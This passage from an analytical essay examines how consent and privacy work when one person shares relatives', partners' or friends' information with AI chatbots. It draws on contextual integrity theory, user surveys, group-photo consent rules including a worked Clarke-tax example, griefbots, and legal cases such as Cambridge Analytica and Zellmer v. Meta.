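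Users may not notice this, because a chatbot feels like a confidant. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 people who used companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI. Several were more willing to seek support from the chatbot than from people they knew. They also knew a company held the record, and many felt powerless over what it did with their data. Chiu and Foote point out that the chat doesn't clearly separate the conversational partner from the system collecting the data. If Alice types "please keep this between us" and the chatbot agrees, she may feel she has negotiated a rule on Dev's behalf, even though the vendor's terms haven't changed.

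### Information and the setting it came from

In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Helen Nissenbaum (2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information from one party to another. Under her theory of contextual integrity, a flow respects privacy if it conforms to the legitimate norms of its social context, such as healthcare, education or family life. The theory does not rely on the idea that information has an owner. Tenants who tell a landlord about their finances lose no privacy on this view, because the norms of renting allow it.

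To check a flow against a norm, an analyst has to specify five parameters: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information moves, for example in confidence, in exchange for money, or because the law requires it. Alice's chat involves at least three steps to check.

| Parameter | Carla tells the group | Alice asks the chatbot | The vendor trains on the chat |
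|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Dev | Dev, Ben, Carla and Alice herself | The same people |
| Sender | Carla, as Dev's cousin | Alice, as a relative seeking help | The vendor, as keeper of the stored chat |
| Recipient | Relatives | The vendor, as a source of advice | The vendor's training system, and possibly later users |
| Type of information | A diagnosis | A diagnosis and a week of family messages | The same text and the patterns in it |
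| Transmission principle | Within the family, perhaps in confidence | To get advice, under terms that only Alice accepted | By default under those terms, without notice to the others |

Consent is only one possible transmission principle. A norm may require it from the subject, from a parent or from nobody. So whether Alice's agreement is enough depends on whether the norms of family life let one relative consent to a company receiving another's diagnosis. They probably don't, although they may well let Alice describe a quarrel to someone outside the family.

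Nissenbaum treats a breach of an established norm as a reason against a new practice, but not a conclusive one. She then weighs the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the context. In medicine, for instance, patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away, which harms their own health and sometimes other people's. Similarly, if relatives expect a company to train on whatever they write to each other, some will stop sharing bad news, and families will be worse at looking after their members.

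The purposes of a context can also weigh against the subject's wishes. Nissenbaum accepts that doctors may have to report an infectious disease against a patient's wishes so that officials can contain it. By the same reasoning, a family's interest in its members' health might justify telling Esha about the hereditary illness even if Dev objected, but that interest gives much less support to telling a vendor.

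### Training that nobody reads

The third column of the table depends on training being a flow of information. A vendor could deny this by arguing that it already had the chat, no employee read it, and software only used it to adjust some weights. If a flow requires information to pass between parties, then this training isn't one, and the theory gives no grounds for objecting to it.

Nissenbaum writes that she is increasingly persuaded by the computer scientist Anupam Datta, who has urged her to add a sixth parameter, use, to her theory because American privacy rules for health and financial data refer to it so often. She is concerned about company takeovers, in which a buyer can obtain data that the acquired company could not simply have handed over. The new parameter would clearly cover training too, because answering Alice and building a product are different uses of a chat by the same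 company.

An analyst could include the purpose in the transmission principle instead of adding a sixth parameter. If the norm is that people pass on a relative's troubles only to get help, training on the chat breaks the condition under which the vendor received it. This seems the better solution, since Nissenbaum sets no limit on what a transmission principle may contain, but it depends on showing that people actually hold such a norm.

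An analyst could also look at what the model later produces. If it repeats Dev's diagnosis to a stranger, the information has clearly flowed to a new recipient. The evidence on memorisation suggests this would be rare for a private chat that went through training once. Inferences are more likely, and Nissenbaum treats them as new information that may need its own norms. For example, a norm that lets people tell a chatbot they are tired does not automatically let the chatbot's owner infer that they are pregnant.

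Her theory has more difficulty with data that seem meaningless on their own, such as mouse clicks and bare GPS coordinates. She concedes that privacy norms don't cover these at all, because nobody can say what type of information they are. A model's weights raise a similar problem, because together they may let someone learn a fact about Dev even though no single weight is such a fact.

### The objection that norms for AI are unsettled

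Contextual integrity evaluates a new practice by comparing it with norms, and people have had only a few years to form any about chatbots. Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, argues that the theory can therefore be used to judge such technologies only in retrospect. If a technology changes the norms and values of a context, the old ones no longer fit and the new ones are not yet established.

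Prégent argues that borrowing norms from another setting doesn't solve the problem. Nissenbaum once compared web searching to using a library, and concluded that search companies should keep queries as confidential as librarians keep borrowing records. Prégent replies that newspapers and television are also public sources of information, and that their norms favour openness. The result depends on which comparison the analyst chooses. Likewise, if a chatbot that gives family advice is compared to a therapist, it should keep everything confidential, but if it is compared to a newspaper's advice column, it may publish the family's troubles as long as it changes the names.

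Even within one context, people may disagree about which norm should prevail. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American librarians' code called for strict confidentiality, while the Patriot Act let the government see borrowing records. Prégent thinks an evaluator's politics would influence which norm they chose.

Her objection is more convincing for training than for the rest of Alice's case. She accepts that the theory works when a new tool enters an established context, such as an AI assistant in a doctor's practice. Family life is also an established context, and it had norms about repeating a cousin's diagnosis long before chatbots existed. Nissenbaum also says that an analyst can evaluate a flow by its effects on interests, values and purposes, without first finding an older practice to compare it with. That avoids bad analogies but leaves a great deal to the analyst's judgement.

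Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, expects companies to exploit that freedom in court. Because they are richer and appear in privacy cases repeatedly, they can find favourable comparisons and argue that their practices serve the purposes of the context. An AI vendor might say that training on family quarrels produces better advice for families. That would be partly true, and a judge would have to weigh it against Dev's interest in keeping his illness private.

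Old norms can also be bad. Van de Poel (2022), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, worries that contextual integrity is biased towards existing practice. For example, many families have a norm against discussing their affairs with outsiders, which can protect an abusive relative. The second stage of Nissenbaum's theory lets an analyst reject such a norm, but the analyst still starts with a presumption in its favour.

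Computer scientists who want to build contextual integrity into AI systems have to write the norms down. *Position* (2025), a critique of their work on language models, found that many studies left the norms vague or used laws and crowdsourced preferences as substitutes. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) calls contextual integrity a "distant ideal", partly because social norms are hard to define. IDP-Bench, a test of how AI models treat other people's privacy, still builds on the theory.

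### Asking users about their own chats

Surveys can at least show whether people already agree on norms about chatbots. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gave 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which someone had shared the respondent's ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied seven details, including the recipient, the purpose, the topic, whether the respondent had been told, and whether identifying information had been removed. Respondents rated how appropriate the sharing was and how much it would concern them.

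They mostly disapproved, with average scores of 37.6 out of 100 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern. Few of the details changed the appropriateness score much.

| Change in the scenario | Effect on appropriateness, in points |
|---|---|
| Not informed of the collection, compared with asked for consent in advance | −4.15 |
| Informed of the collection, compared with asked for consent in advance | −0.37 (no clear effect) |
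| Identifying details left in | −2.03 |
| Conversations not anonymised | −1.36 |
| Used to train future AI models, compared with improving users' experience | −0.38 (no clear effect) |
| Conversations about social life and relationships, compared with all conversations | −1.50 (no clear effect) |

Tran and colleagues conclude that consent matters, but their figures support the narrower claim that people objected to not being told. Telling people without asking scored almost as well as asking in advance. Whether the recipient was a hospital, a university researcher or a big technology company made no clear difference.

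This fits poorly with contextual integrity, since earlier scenario studies that Nissenbaum cites found that people respond to all five parameters. Tran and colleagues suggest that respondents may have disliked any sharing of chats so much that the details hardly mattered. Respondents may also have had no settled expectations about who should receive chatbot data, which would support Prégent.

The study has a more basic limit for third parties, because every scenario was about "your" conversations and respondents answered as Alice. Even when the topic was their relationships, nobody asked what the friend or partner would think. A vendor can't use these results to show that Ben and Carla would be content with a notice, especially since the notice would go only to Alice.

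### Comparing the sender with the subject

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Not My Agent, Not My Boundary?*, come closer to the problem because they put some participants in Dev's position. They gave 169 American adults scenarios, drawn from an existing collection, in which sharing the information would break a privacy norm. In 41 of the 61 scenarios, one person was passing on another's private information. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to imagine being the sender, the subject or the recipient, and to imagine that either the sender or the sender's AI agent wrote the message.

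For each scenario, participants saw nine versions of the message, which combined three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability. The vaguest version of one message said that an unnamed friend was settling into a healthier routine. The fullest version gave her name, mentioned that she jogged at the park each morning, and named the place where she had attended a meeting. Participants marked every version they would be comfortable with, which gave the researchers 1,681 sets of limits.

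Subjects and senders accepted about equally many messages, although the researchers had expected the role to matter and earlier research suggested that subjects would be the most protective. In the statistical model, the odds of a subject accepting a message were about 1.03 times a sender's (difference in log-odds 0.028, standard error 0.222). An approximate 95 per cent interval runs from 0.67 to 1.59 times, so the study could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

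Other effects were clearer when the information was about someone else. Adding identifying details reduced acceptance much more than adding other details did. Recipients minded identifying details less than senders and subjects did. People in all roles became more sensitive to these details when an AI agent sent the message, though using an agent did not clearly lower acceptance overall.

The result is about averages, so it doesn't show that Alice can be trusted to set limits for Dev in particular. People in the same role disagreed a great deal. Guo and colleagues measured agreement among people judging the same scenario in the same role, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is about what chance would produce. People in Dev's role, whose information was shared, scored 0.37 when a person sent the message and 0.32 when an AI agent did. With so little agreement among them, a typical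 sender's limits are a poor guide to what Dev wants. The study also didn't compare real senders with the friends or relatives whose information they were sharing.

The study also shows that whether people accept a message can depend on how it is written, which a simple yes-or-no norm would miss. Although every scenario was supposed to break a norm, participants accepted at least one version of the message in 87 per cent of cases. Many people who would object to Carla's message as she wrote it might accept "someone in the family is ill". But the recipients in the study were people such as friends or colleagues, and no participant judged sending the message to a company that would store it and train on it.

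### Effects on whole groups

Petronio and Nissenbaum both start from information about particular people, while Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, starts from what companies want data for. She argues that the most powerful technology companies collect data mainly to learn how people relate to each other across a population. They can then apply what they learn to anyone who shares the relevant features, including people who gave them no data. The LPE Project's *Data Governance for a Society of Equals* calls these links between people "horizontal data relations" and argues that the law should treat them as central because they are the purpose of the business.

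Suppose a vendor trains a model on thousands of family chats that mention hereditary illnesses, and the model becomes good at guessing from ordinary messages which families carry one. An insurer then uses it to decide whose prices to raise. Even if everyone in the chats agreed to the training, the people who pay more might belong to families who were never in the data.

Adding more consents would not help the people affected, because each consent covers one person's record, while the harm comes from the pattern across all the records. One family's refusal would hardly change that pattern, so the family can do almost nothing to protect itself or anyone else. Viljoen therefore argues that individual rights over data cannot represent population-level interests.

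In her view, the wrong is that data can create or worsen unjust relations between people, especially inequality. She thinks existing law pays too much attention to the harm that data collection can also do to the person it describes. She proposes that democratic institutions decide what companies may do with data. For the family chats, a legislature might ban insurers from using such a model but allow a public health service to train one on the same messages to help people find genetic counselling.

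One objection is that a collective body can override the people it is supposed to protect. A majority might decide that the benefits of medical AI justify training on private diagnoses, and people with rare illnesses would seldom have the votes to stop it. Dev may also object for reasons unrelated to inequality, such as not wanting strangers to read about his illness. A system could give everyone some protections that no vote can remove, such as a right to keep identifiable diagnoses out of training, and leave the remaining decisions to a public body. That would be compatible with Viljoen's argument, since she claims that individual rights are insufficient. But the problem of Dev's consent would return for whatever those protections cover.

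Somebody must also decide who belongs to the group. A panel of the vendor's users would represent Alice and leave out Dev, much as the terms of service do. A national legislature would include both but not the model's foreign users. The state-enforced collective duties that Munch and Mainz suggest would raise the same question.

### Where the accounts disagree

The theories differ most clearly when Dev refuses something, such as when Carla wants to warn Esha and he forbids it. Under communication privacy management, Dev is the original owner of the information and expects Carla to follow his rule, although Petronio and colleagues recognise that confidants sometimes break a rule because they fear for someone's safety. Nissenbaum could favour telling Esha, because looking after each other's health is one of the purposes of family life. Viljoen's theory offers little guidance for a single family,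 but it bears on general rules, such as whether clinics should be able to contact patients' relatives.

If everyone in the family agrees to training, the first theory gives no grounds for objection, because no co-owner has broken a rule, but the other two still might. For Nissenbaum, the agreement counts strongly in favour of training, but training could still be wrong if it damaged the purposes families serve. Viljoen would still want to know who would use the model and on whom.

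These answers could all be partly right, because they address different complaints. Dev can complain that Carla broke her word, that the vendor took a family message out of its setting, or that the resulting model disadvantages people with his illness. A vendor can resolve one of these complaints without resolving the others.

### A chatbot that imitates a former partner

Messages between partners are an especially hard case, because both people wrote them and both have a claim to the history. Suppose Ben's former partner, Farah, has kept four years of their messages and uses them to build a chatbot that replies as Ben would. She could put a selection of the messages into the model's input and ask it to continue in his style, which changes no weights. Or she could train an existing model further, with her messages as the prompts and Ben's replies as the answers to predict. The penalty for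 each reply is then

−Σ log P(next token in Ben's reply | Farah's message and Ben's reply so far).

The software adds up the penalty over Ben's words only, so the model learns to sound like him, even though the record is part of a shared history.

Farah has a reasonable defence. Ben sent her the messages, she may reread them, and she may be practising a difficult conversation or trying to understand a relationship that hurt her. If everything runs on her own computer, nobody else learns anything. Communication privacy management then gives little ground for objecting, since its rules concern who may know something and how much, and Farah already knows it all. Without a parameter for how information is used, contextual integrity also gives little ground, unless the norms of intimacy already limit what partners may do with each other's messages.

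Ben could still reasonably object that someone else is deciding what he appears to say. The chatbot may produce an apology he never made or an opinion he doesn't hold, in a style his friends would recognise. Rumbold and Wilson base privacy on an interest in controlling how one presents oneself, which explains Ben's objection better than any rule about access. That interest also suggests drawing a line between Farah's private use, which takes little of that control from Ben, and showing the replies to his friends or publishing the chatbot, which takes a great deal.

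If Farah uses a commercial service, the vendor also receives Ben's messages, which makes his complaint stronger. Such a service could require the agreement of any living person it imitates. Letting Farah agree on Ben's behalf would make little sense, since the service depends on his words.

An employer might build a chatbot from a former employee's emails so that new staff can ask it how things work. Under workplace norms, a successor can generally read old project files, and much of the correspondence was about the employer's business. But staff often can't refuse such a scheme without risking their jobs, so their individual consent is weak evidence of what they want. Viljoen's approach is more practical here than it is for families, because a trade union could negotiate limits for everyone. For example, the system might be allowed to answer questions from project documents but not to imitate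 a named person or use private messages between colleagues. Without the limit on private messages, the former employee might agree to a simulation that also reveals what others told them in confidence.

### Simulating the dead

A dead person can't negotiate over how their messages are used, and the messages usually pass to relatives who want different things. *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024), by the AI ethicists Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, separates the interests of people in three roles when an AI simulates someone who has died. The data donor is the person whose data the simulation uses, the data recipient holds that data after the donor's death, and the service interactant talks to the simulation. The recipient and the interactant may be the same relative.

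Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska use imagined cases to show why one person's agreement is not enough. In one, a woman builds a simulation of her grandmother, who never agreed to it. After a free trial ends, the simulation starts advertising food delivery in the grandmother's style. In another, an elderly man secretly buys a 20-year subscription to a simulation of himself. After he dies, his adult children start receiving messages from it without having consented, and they can't have it switched off because the contract was his. The researchers recommend that providers get consent from both the person being simulated and the people who will interact with the simulation, and offer a respectful way to retire it.

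Recent cases show relatives making these decisions. In May 2025, an Arizona court watched an AI-generated video of Christopher Pelkey, who had died in a road-rage shooting, addressing the man who shot him. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote its words. The video shows how readily a relative can assume the right to speak for someone, even without a model trained on his messages. In August 2025, the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed a simulation of Joaquin Oliver, who died in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. His parents created it to support their campaign against gun violence. In both cases, the family could say they knew the dead person better than anyone, but he could not correct them.

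An older case is closer to Alice's because it used private messages from several people. After her friend Roman Mazurenko died in 2015, Eugenia Kuyda, whose company later launched Replika, asked his friends and relatives for the messages he had sent them, which she used to build a chatbot. Each friend or relative could decide whether to share the messages from their own conversations with him, but people he had merely mentioned had no such choice.

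The roles of donor, recipient and interactant do not cover those people. If Dev's grandmother had agreed to a simulation before she died, she could have permitted the use of her own words and stories. But her messages might mention Dev's illness, and her consent would not cover the simulation repeating that news to a grandchild who had never heard it. The family could ask Dev, or remove the message before anyone builds the simulation.

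## Counting several people's consent: the case of group photos

If Ben would let a vendor train on the family chat and Carla wouldn't, somebody needs a rule for combining their answers. Computer scientists have worked on such rules since at least 2009, mostly for group photos on social media. A group photo raises much the same problem as a group chat, because one person uploads it and several people appear in it. Social networks usually let the uploader choose who sees it. Thomas, Grier and Nicol (2010), in *unFriendly*, pointed out that the other people in the photo get little protection from their own privacy settings, which cover only what they upload themselves.

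### Six rules for one photo

Suppose Alice wants to post a photo of herself, Ben and Carla at a party. Posting it is worth +6 to Alice, +2 to Ben and −5 to Carla, who told her employer she was ill that day. Not posting it is worth 0 to everyone.

| Rule | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The uploader decides | Alice wants to post | Post |
| Any one person's agreement is enough | Alice and Ben both agree | Post |
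| Majority | Two in favour, one against | Post |
| Everyone has a veto | Carla objects | Don't post |
| Strength of interest | 6 + 2 − 5 = +3 | Post |
| Partial release | Alice blurs Carla's face | Post an altered photo |

The first two rules lead to different results if someone besides Alice has a copy. The second rule, which lawyers call one-party consent when it applies to recorded calls, would let Ben post the photo even if Alice changed her mind.

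Majority voting doesn't account for how much people care. If the photo would get Carla fired and she rated that outcome −50, she would still lose by two votes to one. A veto has the opposite fault, because Carla could block the photo over a bad haircut. *Multiparty Privacy in Social Media*, a review of these methods, criticises both for combining preferences in the same way whatever is at stake.

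Adding up the numbers is one way to take strength of interest into account. In *Resolving Multi-party Privacy Conflicts in Social Media*, Such and Criado (2015) proposed another, based on three principles. People should not share an item that would harm anyone involved. If it would harm nobody and sharing it matters to someone involved, they should share it. Otherwise the majority decides. Carla's −5 probably counts as harm, so this method would keep the photo offline even though the sum is positive.

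Such and Criado's software estimates how sensitive a photo is for each person without asking anyone for numbers. It bases the estimate on how close a friend must be before that person would let the friend see the photo. It then proposes a solution, which anyone can reject. In a user study, its proposals matched what participants said they would do more often than those of earlier methods. This suggests that the software's principles are close to ordinary good manners. But friends give way to each other partly because they want to stay friends, and an AI vendor has no such relationship with Carla.

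### Taxing the person who changes the result

Adding up people's numbers gives them a reason to exaggerate, since Carla could claim −100 and win. Squicciarini, Shehab and Paci (2009), in *Collective Privacy Management in Social Networks*, tried to solve this by applying the Clarke tax, an existing method for group decisions, to shared photos. Each person privately states what every option is worth to them, and the software picks the option with the highest total. Anyone whose bid changed the result pays a tax equal to what the change cost the others:

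tax on person i = max over g of Σ(j≠i) v_j(g) − Σ(j≠i) v_j(g*)

Here v_j(g) is the value person j puts on option g, and g* is the winning option. The first term is the highest total value the others could have had without person i, and the second is the total value they get from g*.

| Person | Value of posting | Best total for the others without this person | Total the others actually get | Tax | Gain or loss after tax |
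|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | +6 | 0 (don't post) | −3 | 3 | +3 |
| Ben | +2 | +1 (post) | +1 | 0 | +2 |
| Carla | −5 | +8 (post) | +8 | 0 | −5 |

The software posts the photo and charges Alice 3 credits, because without her the sum would have been 2 − 5 = −3 and the photo would have stayed offline. Ben pays nothing, since Alice and Carla's numbers add up to +1 and the photo would have been posted without him. Carla pays nothing either, but she bears a loss of 5 and receives no compensation. Alice's 3 credits go to the social network. After this charge, the three people together are as well off as if nobody had posted the photo.

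The tax discourages lying. If Carla claims −9, the sum falls to −1 and the photo stays offline, but she must pay the 8 that Alice and Ben lose, which is more than the 5 she avoids losing. Alice doesn't gain by understating her interest either. If she claims 4, the photo still goes online and she still pays 3. If she claims 2, the photo stays offline.

If Alice's tax went to Carla, which might seem fairer, Carla would again have a reason to exaggerate her loss. She could claim a loss of 7.9, which would leave the sum just above zero and raise Alice's tax to 5.9. After receiving that money, Carla would end up 0.9 ahead.

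Blurring produces an even odder result. Suppose blurring Carla's face makes the photo worth 4 to Alice, 1 to Ben and −1 to Carla. The total is 4, so the blurred photo beats the clear one. But Alice and Ben alone would have chosen the clear photo, which was worth 8 to them instead of 5. Carla's bid changed the result, so she must pay the difference, 3 credits, to have her own face blurred. This case did not arise for Squicciarini and colleagues because they ruled out altering photos, arguing that it would make them less valuable.

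This result is hard to accept if Carla has a claim over how others show her. As Healey argues, consent cancels a duty to the person who gives it, so Alice's enjoyment of the photo can't cancel a duty she owes to Carla. The tax selects the option with the highest total value, even if someone doesn't consent to it. A veto respects a claim like Carla's, while the other rules let people override it. If she has no claim, it is unclear why Alice should hold a vote at all. Majority voting and the tax make more sense for things that belong equally to everyone, such as the name of a shared album.

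The scheme also gives Alice, the uploader, considerable control before anyone bids. A person becomes a co-owner only if someone has tagged them and Alice accepts them. In Squicciarini and colleagues' example, she earns 100 credits for a photo and 70 more for each co-owner she accepts, and each co-owner earns 50. People who share a lot can therefore build up more credits than people who rarely share, although the second group may care more about privacy. Squicciarini and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes people can put a value on each option, and that bidding on hundreds of photos would be tedious. They suggest reusing earlier decisions for similar photos.

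### How people settle photo conflicts

For *Moving beyond untagging* (2010), Besmer and Lipford ran a focus group about tagged photos, then designed and tested a tool that let a tagged person ask the uploader to remove a photo or show it to fewer people. According to a summary in *Photo Privacy Conflicts in Social Media* (Such, Porter and colleagues, 2017), uploaders were generally very accommodating, and participants tended to see a photo as belonging jointly to the people in it. People could also remove their own name from a photo, but *Multiparty Privacy in Social Media* reports that many felt uncomfortable doing this because it might offend the person who had tagged them.

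Such and colleagues then surveyed a much larger sample, 1,033 Americans recruited through a website for small paid tasks. They asked 496 of them about the last photo they had shared that caused a conflict, and the other 537 about the last photo of themselves that caused a conflict after someone else shared it. The two groups described different photos, so their answers can't be paired as two sides of the same conflict.

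Only 6.5 per cent of the uploaders said they had asked everyone before posting, and 4 per cent of the other group said anyone had asked them. The survey covered only photos that led to a conflict, so these figures do not show how often people ask permission in general. If asking prevents conflicts, the survey will have missed most of the photos people asked about. About a quarter of uploaders said they usually ask permission.

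People rarely compromised once a conflict had started. In 338 cases the uploader removed the photo, and respondents considered all of these conflicts resolved. In 441 cases nobody did anything, and respondents considered only 32 per cent of these conflicts resolved. These two outcomes made up 75 per cent of all cases. Only 11 uploaders cropped or blurred the photo, although respondents considered all of those conflicts resolved. People may not think of releasing only part of a photo, or may find it too much trouble.

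The survey also shows why a system shouldn't treat silence as agreement. Of the people who were unhappy about a photo of themselves, 53 per cent never complained, often because they didn't want to upset the uploader or anyone else in the picture. Among those who stayed silent, 64 per cent considered the conflict unresolved. Uploaders said that 86 per cent of their conflicts had been resolved, while the people in the photos said that 54 per cent of theirs had been.

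*Analyzing Privacy Dynamics within Groups using Gamified Auctions* (Aydin, Ulusoy and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent experiment that used a real decision rule. Forty participants each played with three software agents in a game based on the Clarke tax. Participants bid between 1 and 20 credits for or against sharing a group picture that included their own photo. After the first round, they saw which side the other players had taken, but not their bids, and could change their own choice and bid.

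Some participants kept pressing for their preference when they knew they were in the minority, which often meant less privacy for other people. Others changed their position to protect someone else. The experiment therefore gives little support to the view that users are purely selfish or purely considerate.

The size of the bids is weaker evidence of how strongly people felt. Under the standard Clarke tax, people pay only if they change the result, and their own bid doesn't set the amount. In the game, winners paid their whole bid, plus a fixed tax of 5 if they changed the result. Participants who expected to win therefore had a reason to bid low.

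Some people also protect others without any formal rule. In the evaluation of *Imago Obscura* (2025), an AI tool that points out privacy risks in images and helps users reduce them, participants brought pictures they had wanted to share but had not. One reason they gave was that sharing would violate the privacy of other people in the picture. Such a tool could make blurring easier, but the uploader would still have to guess what the others want.

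Uploaders may also leave the decision to an AI assistant. *IDP-Bench* (2026) includes test cases in which one user's vague instruction could lead a model to reveal information about people who haven't consented. One case involves a photo of a user and two friends at a private house party, and many of the user's followers are coworkers and acquaintances. If the assistant simply posts the photo, it applies the uploader rule, though probably nobody chose that rule.

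### What a veto does to training data

A veto looks like the safest rule for Carla, but it would greatly change which conversations a vendor could train on. Suppose each person in a record agrees to training with probability 0.8, independently of the others. If everyone must agree, a record with *n* people is usable with probability 0.8ⁿ.

| Rule | Two people | Five people | Ten people |
|---|---|---|---|
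| The account holder decides | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Any one person's agreement is enough | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| More than half must agree | 64% | 94% | 97% |
| Everyone must agree | 64% | 33% | 11% |

If a vendor starts with 1,000 chats of each size, a veto leaves about 640 two-person chats, 328 five-person chats and 107 ten-person chats. The share of two-person chats rises from a third to about 60 per cent, while the share of ten-person chats falls to 10 per cent. A model trained on the remaining chats would have relatively few examples of how people argue in meetings or make plans in large families, so it might give worse advice about groups, including to people who were willing to contribute. Some mathematical privacy guarantees for training create a similar bias against records involving many people.

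Assuming independence probably overstates the loss. Friends and relatives often have similar attitudes to privacy, so if one person in a group agrees, the others are more likely to agree too. If everyone in a group always gave the same answer, 80 per cent of records would be kept, whatever the size of the group. But people would presumably refuse more often for chats about illness, sex or family quarrels, so those subjects would become rarer in the data, even among two-person chats.

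For text, partial release would mean deleting the messages of anyone who refuses. If everyone writes equally often, the vendor keeps about 80 per cent of the messages whatever the group's size. But the remaining messages may make little sense, and they may quote or answer the deleted ones. If Carla's message is deleted but Ben's reply says he is sorry to hear about Dev's illness, the deletion has not protected Dev. Squicciarini and colleagues noticed a related problem with jointly written documents, where one author's contribution cannot always be separated without making the rest unintelligible.

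A veto also gives each person bargaining power. In the photo example, posting is worth 8 credits to Alice and Ben together, so Carla could demand almost 8 for her agreement, although 5 would cover her loss. If Ben also has a veto, he could pretend to dislike the photo and ask for a share.

Holdouts seem unlikely to matter much for ordinary chats, because one conversation is worth so little to a vendor that it would drop the conversation instead of negotiating. They could matter more for a valuable collection, such as ten years of an engineering firm's email, where a single former employee could block thousands of exchanges by refusing consent. The firm could reduce this problem by letting people remove their own messages without blocking the rest.

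A violent partner who could veto the advice Alice gets could cut her off from help. A veto over training does her less harm, because she still gets the advice and he can only stop the vendor from training on the conversation afterwards.

### People who can't be reached or safely asked

The 80 per cent figure assumes that the vendor can ask everyone, which is often unrealistic. Suppose it can reach each person with probability 0.7, and 80 per cent of those it reaches agree. If silence counts as refusal, each person's chance of giving permission is 0.56, and 5.5 per cent of five-person chats can be used. If silence counts as agreement, each person's chance of not refusing is 0.86, and 47 per cent can be used. How the vendor treats silence can therefore matter as much as the rule for combining answers, and the photo survey gives a reason not to treat silence as agreement.

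Strangers are the hardest to reach. *Do You Know You Are Tracked by Photos That You Didn't Take* (2021) notes that researchers have made very limited efforts to protect people in the background of others' photos. Identifying a stranger who is not among the uploader's contacts could require searching through every user of the network. To ask strangers for permission, the network would therefore need to run face recognition on them first. Similarly, a vendor would have to identify Alice's neighbour to ask her about the voice note, even though she may be best protected if the vendor doesn't know who she is.

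Asking for consent can also reveal what it is supposed to protect. If a vendor writes to Dev for permission to train on a message about his illness, he learns that someone in the family has told others. He may work out that it was Carla, and that Alice has shown the family's messages to a company. Asking Esha would be worse, because she could learn from the request that her brother has a hereditary illness.

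A vendor could reveal less by letting people state in advance whether they object to training on any conversations that mention them, without saying whether such conversations exist. But the vendor would need names or other details to match objections to chats, and many people share a name. Deleting Dev's diagnosis before training would avoid asking him anything, and in his case this looks better than a vote or a veto.

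### Cambridge Analytica

The one-person rule avoids having to ask everyone, but it lets a few people expose a very large number of others. In 2014, Cambridge Analytica, a consulting company that built profiles of voters, worked with the researcher Aleksandr Kogan to collect Facebook data through a personality survey. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, described what happened in its 2019 opinion *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC*.

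About 250,000 to 270,000 Americans used the survey app in return for a few dollars. Facebook's system for outside developers also allowed the app to collect data about their friends, who had no contact with it. The app collected the names, birthdates, genders, locations and liked public pages of 50 to 65 million friends, or at least 185 per user on average. MediaPost's *Cambridge Analytica Duped Facebook Users, FTC Finds* gives Facebook's higher estimate of up to 87 million friends.

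Kogan also used the app users' survey responses and page likes to train an algorithm that predicted personality from likes alone. He then applied it to the users' friends, who had answered no questions. The users' permission thus gave him both their friends' data and a way to interpret it.

Half of the survey participants initially refused to give the app access to their Facebook data. The company and Kogan then added a promise that the app would "NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". This was false, because the app collected each user's Facebook ID. If the participants' friends had been asked and had refused at the same rate, tens of millions of them would have said no.

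The FTC charged the company with deceiving the app's users and with making false claims about its participation in a programme for transferring European data. Neither charge rested on the friends' lack of consent, and the FTC did not charge the company with unfair treatment. The company, which was bankrupt, did not contest the facts. If it had asked users honestly, the main charge would not have applied, but their friends would have been just as exposed.

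The FTC's remedy was broader than its charge, requiring Cambridge Analytica to delete the data collected through the app and any algorithms or equations derived from it. A comparable order would require an AI vendor to delete stored chats and the models trained on them.

### A face in someone else's photo

Clayton Zellmer never used Facebook, but his friends uploaded photos of him. He sued under an Illinois law that requires companies to inform people in writing and get their written permission before collecting certain biometric data, including fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of face geometry. In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered whether Facebook needed Zellmer's own consent.

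The dispute was about Tag Suggestions, a feature that suggested names for the people in a photo. Facebook's software found each face, cropped and straightened it, and converted it into a string of numbers called a face signature. The software compared this signature with stored face templates of the uploader's Facebook friends who had turned on face recognition, then deleted the signature. Facebook had no template for Zellmer because he did not have an account.

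The trial court had ruled for Facebook partly because it thought the company could not get consent from every stranger in its users' photos. The Ninth Circuit rejected this reasoning. The law protects "a person's or a customer's" biometric data, so it covers people who have no relationship with the company. If Facebook had collected Zellmer's biometric data without his consent, however hard it was to ask him, it would have broken the law.

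Facebook still won, because the appeals court held that the law covers only data that can identify someone and found no real dispute that Facebook's face signatures could not identify non-users. The signatures could predict age and gender, but that was not enough to identify a person, and the software had once matched Zellmer to a woman. The court did not decide whether making a signature and deleting it almost immediately would otherwise count as collecting it.

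An AI vendor might similarly argue that training turns Carla's message into numbers that identify nobody, but that argument would not cover the stored chat. The chat may contain her name, and the vendor may keep it for years, whereas Facebook kept a face signature for a fraction of a second. The Illinois law would not help Carla anyway, because it covers only biometric data, not typed messages. It could help the neighbour if a vendor used Alice's recording to make a voiceprint that could identify the neighbour.

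The decision may have limited influence. In *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* (2024), a post on his blog, the law professor Eric Goldman points out that the Ninth Circuit is not ordinarily the leading authority on an Illinois statute. If other courts disagreed with its reading, he writes, the Illinois Supreme Court or the US Supreme Court might have to settle it.

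## United States recording law: one party or all parties

Telephone calls are easy to record, so American lawmakers had to decide long before chatbots existed whether one person in a conversation could consent to recording on behalf of the others. Federal law follows a one-party rule, under which the consent of any participant is enough. California follows an all-party rule in many situations, which requires everyone's consent. People whose words ended up in AI transcripts are now suing under both laws.

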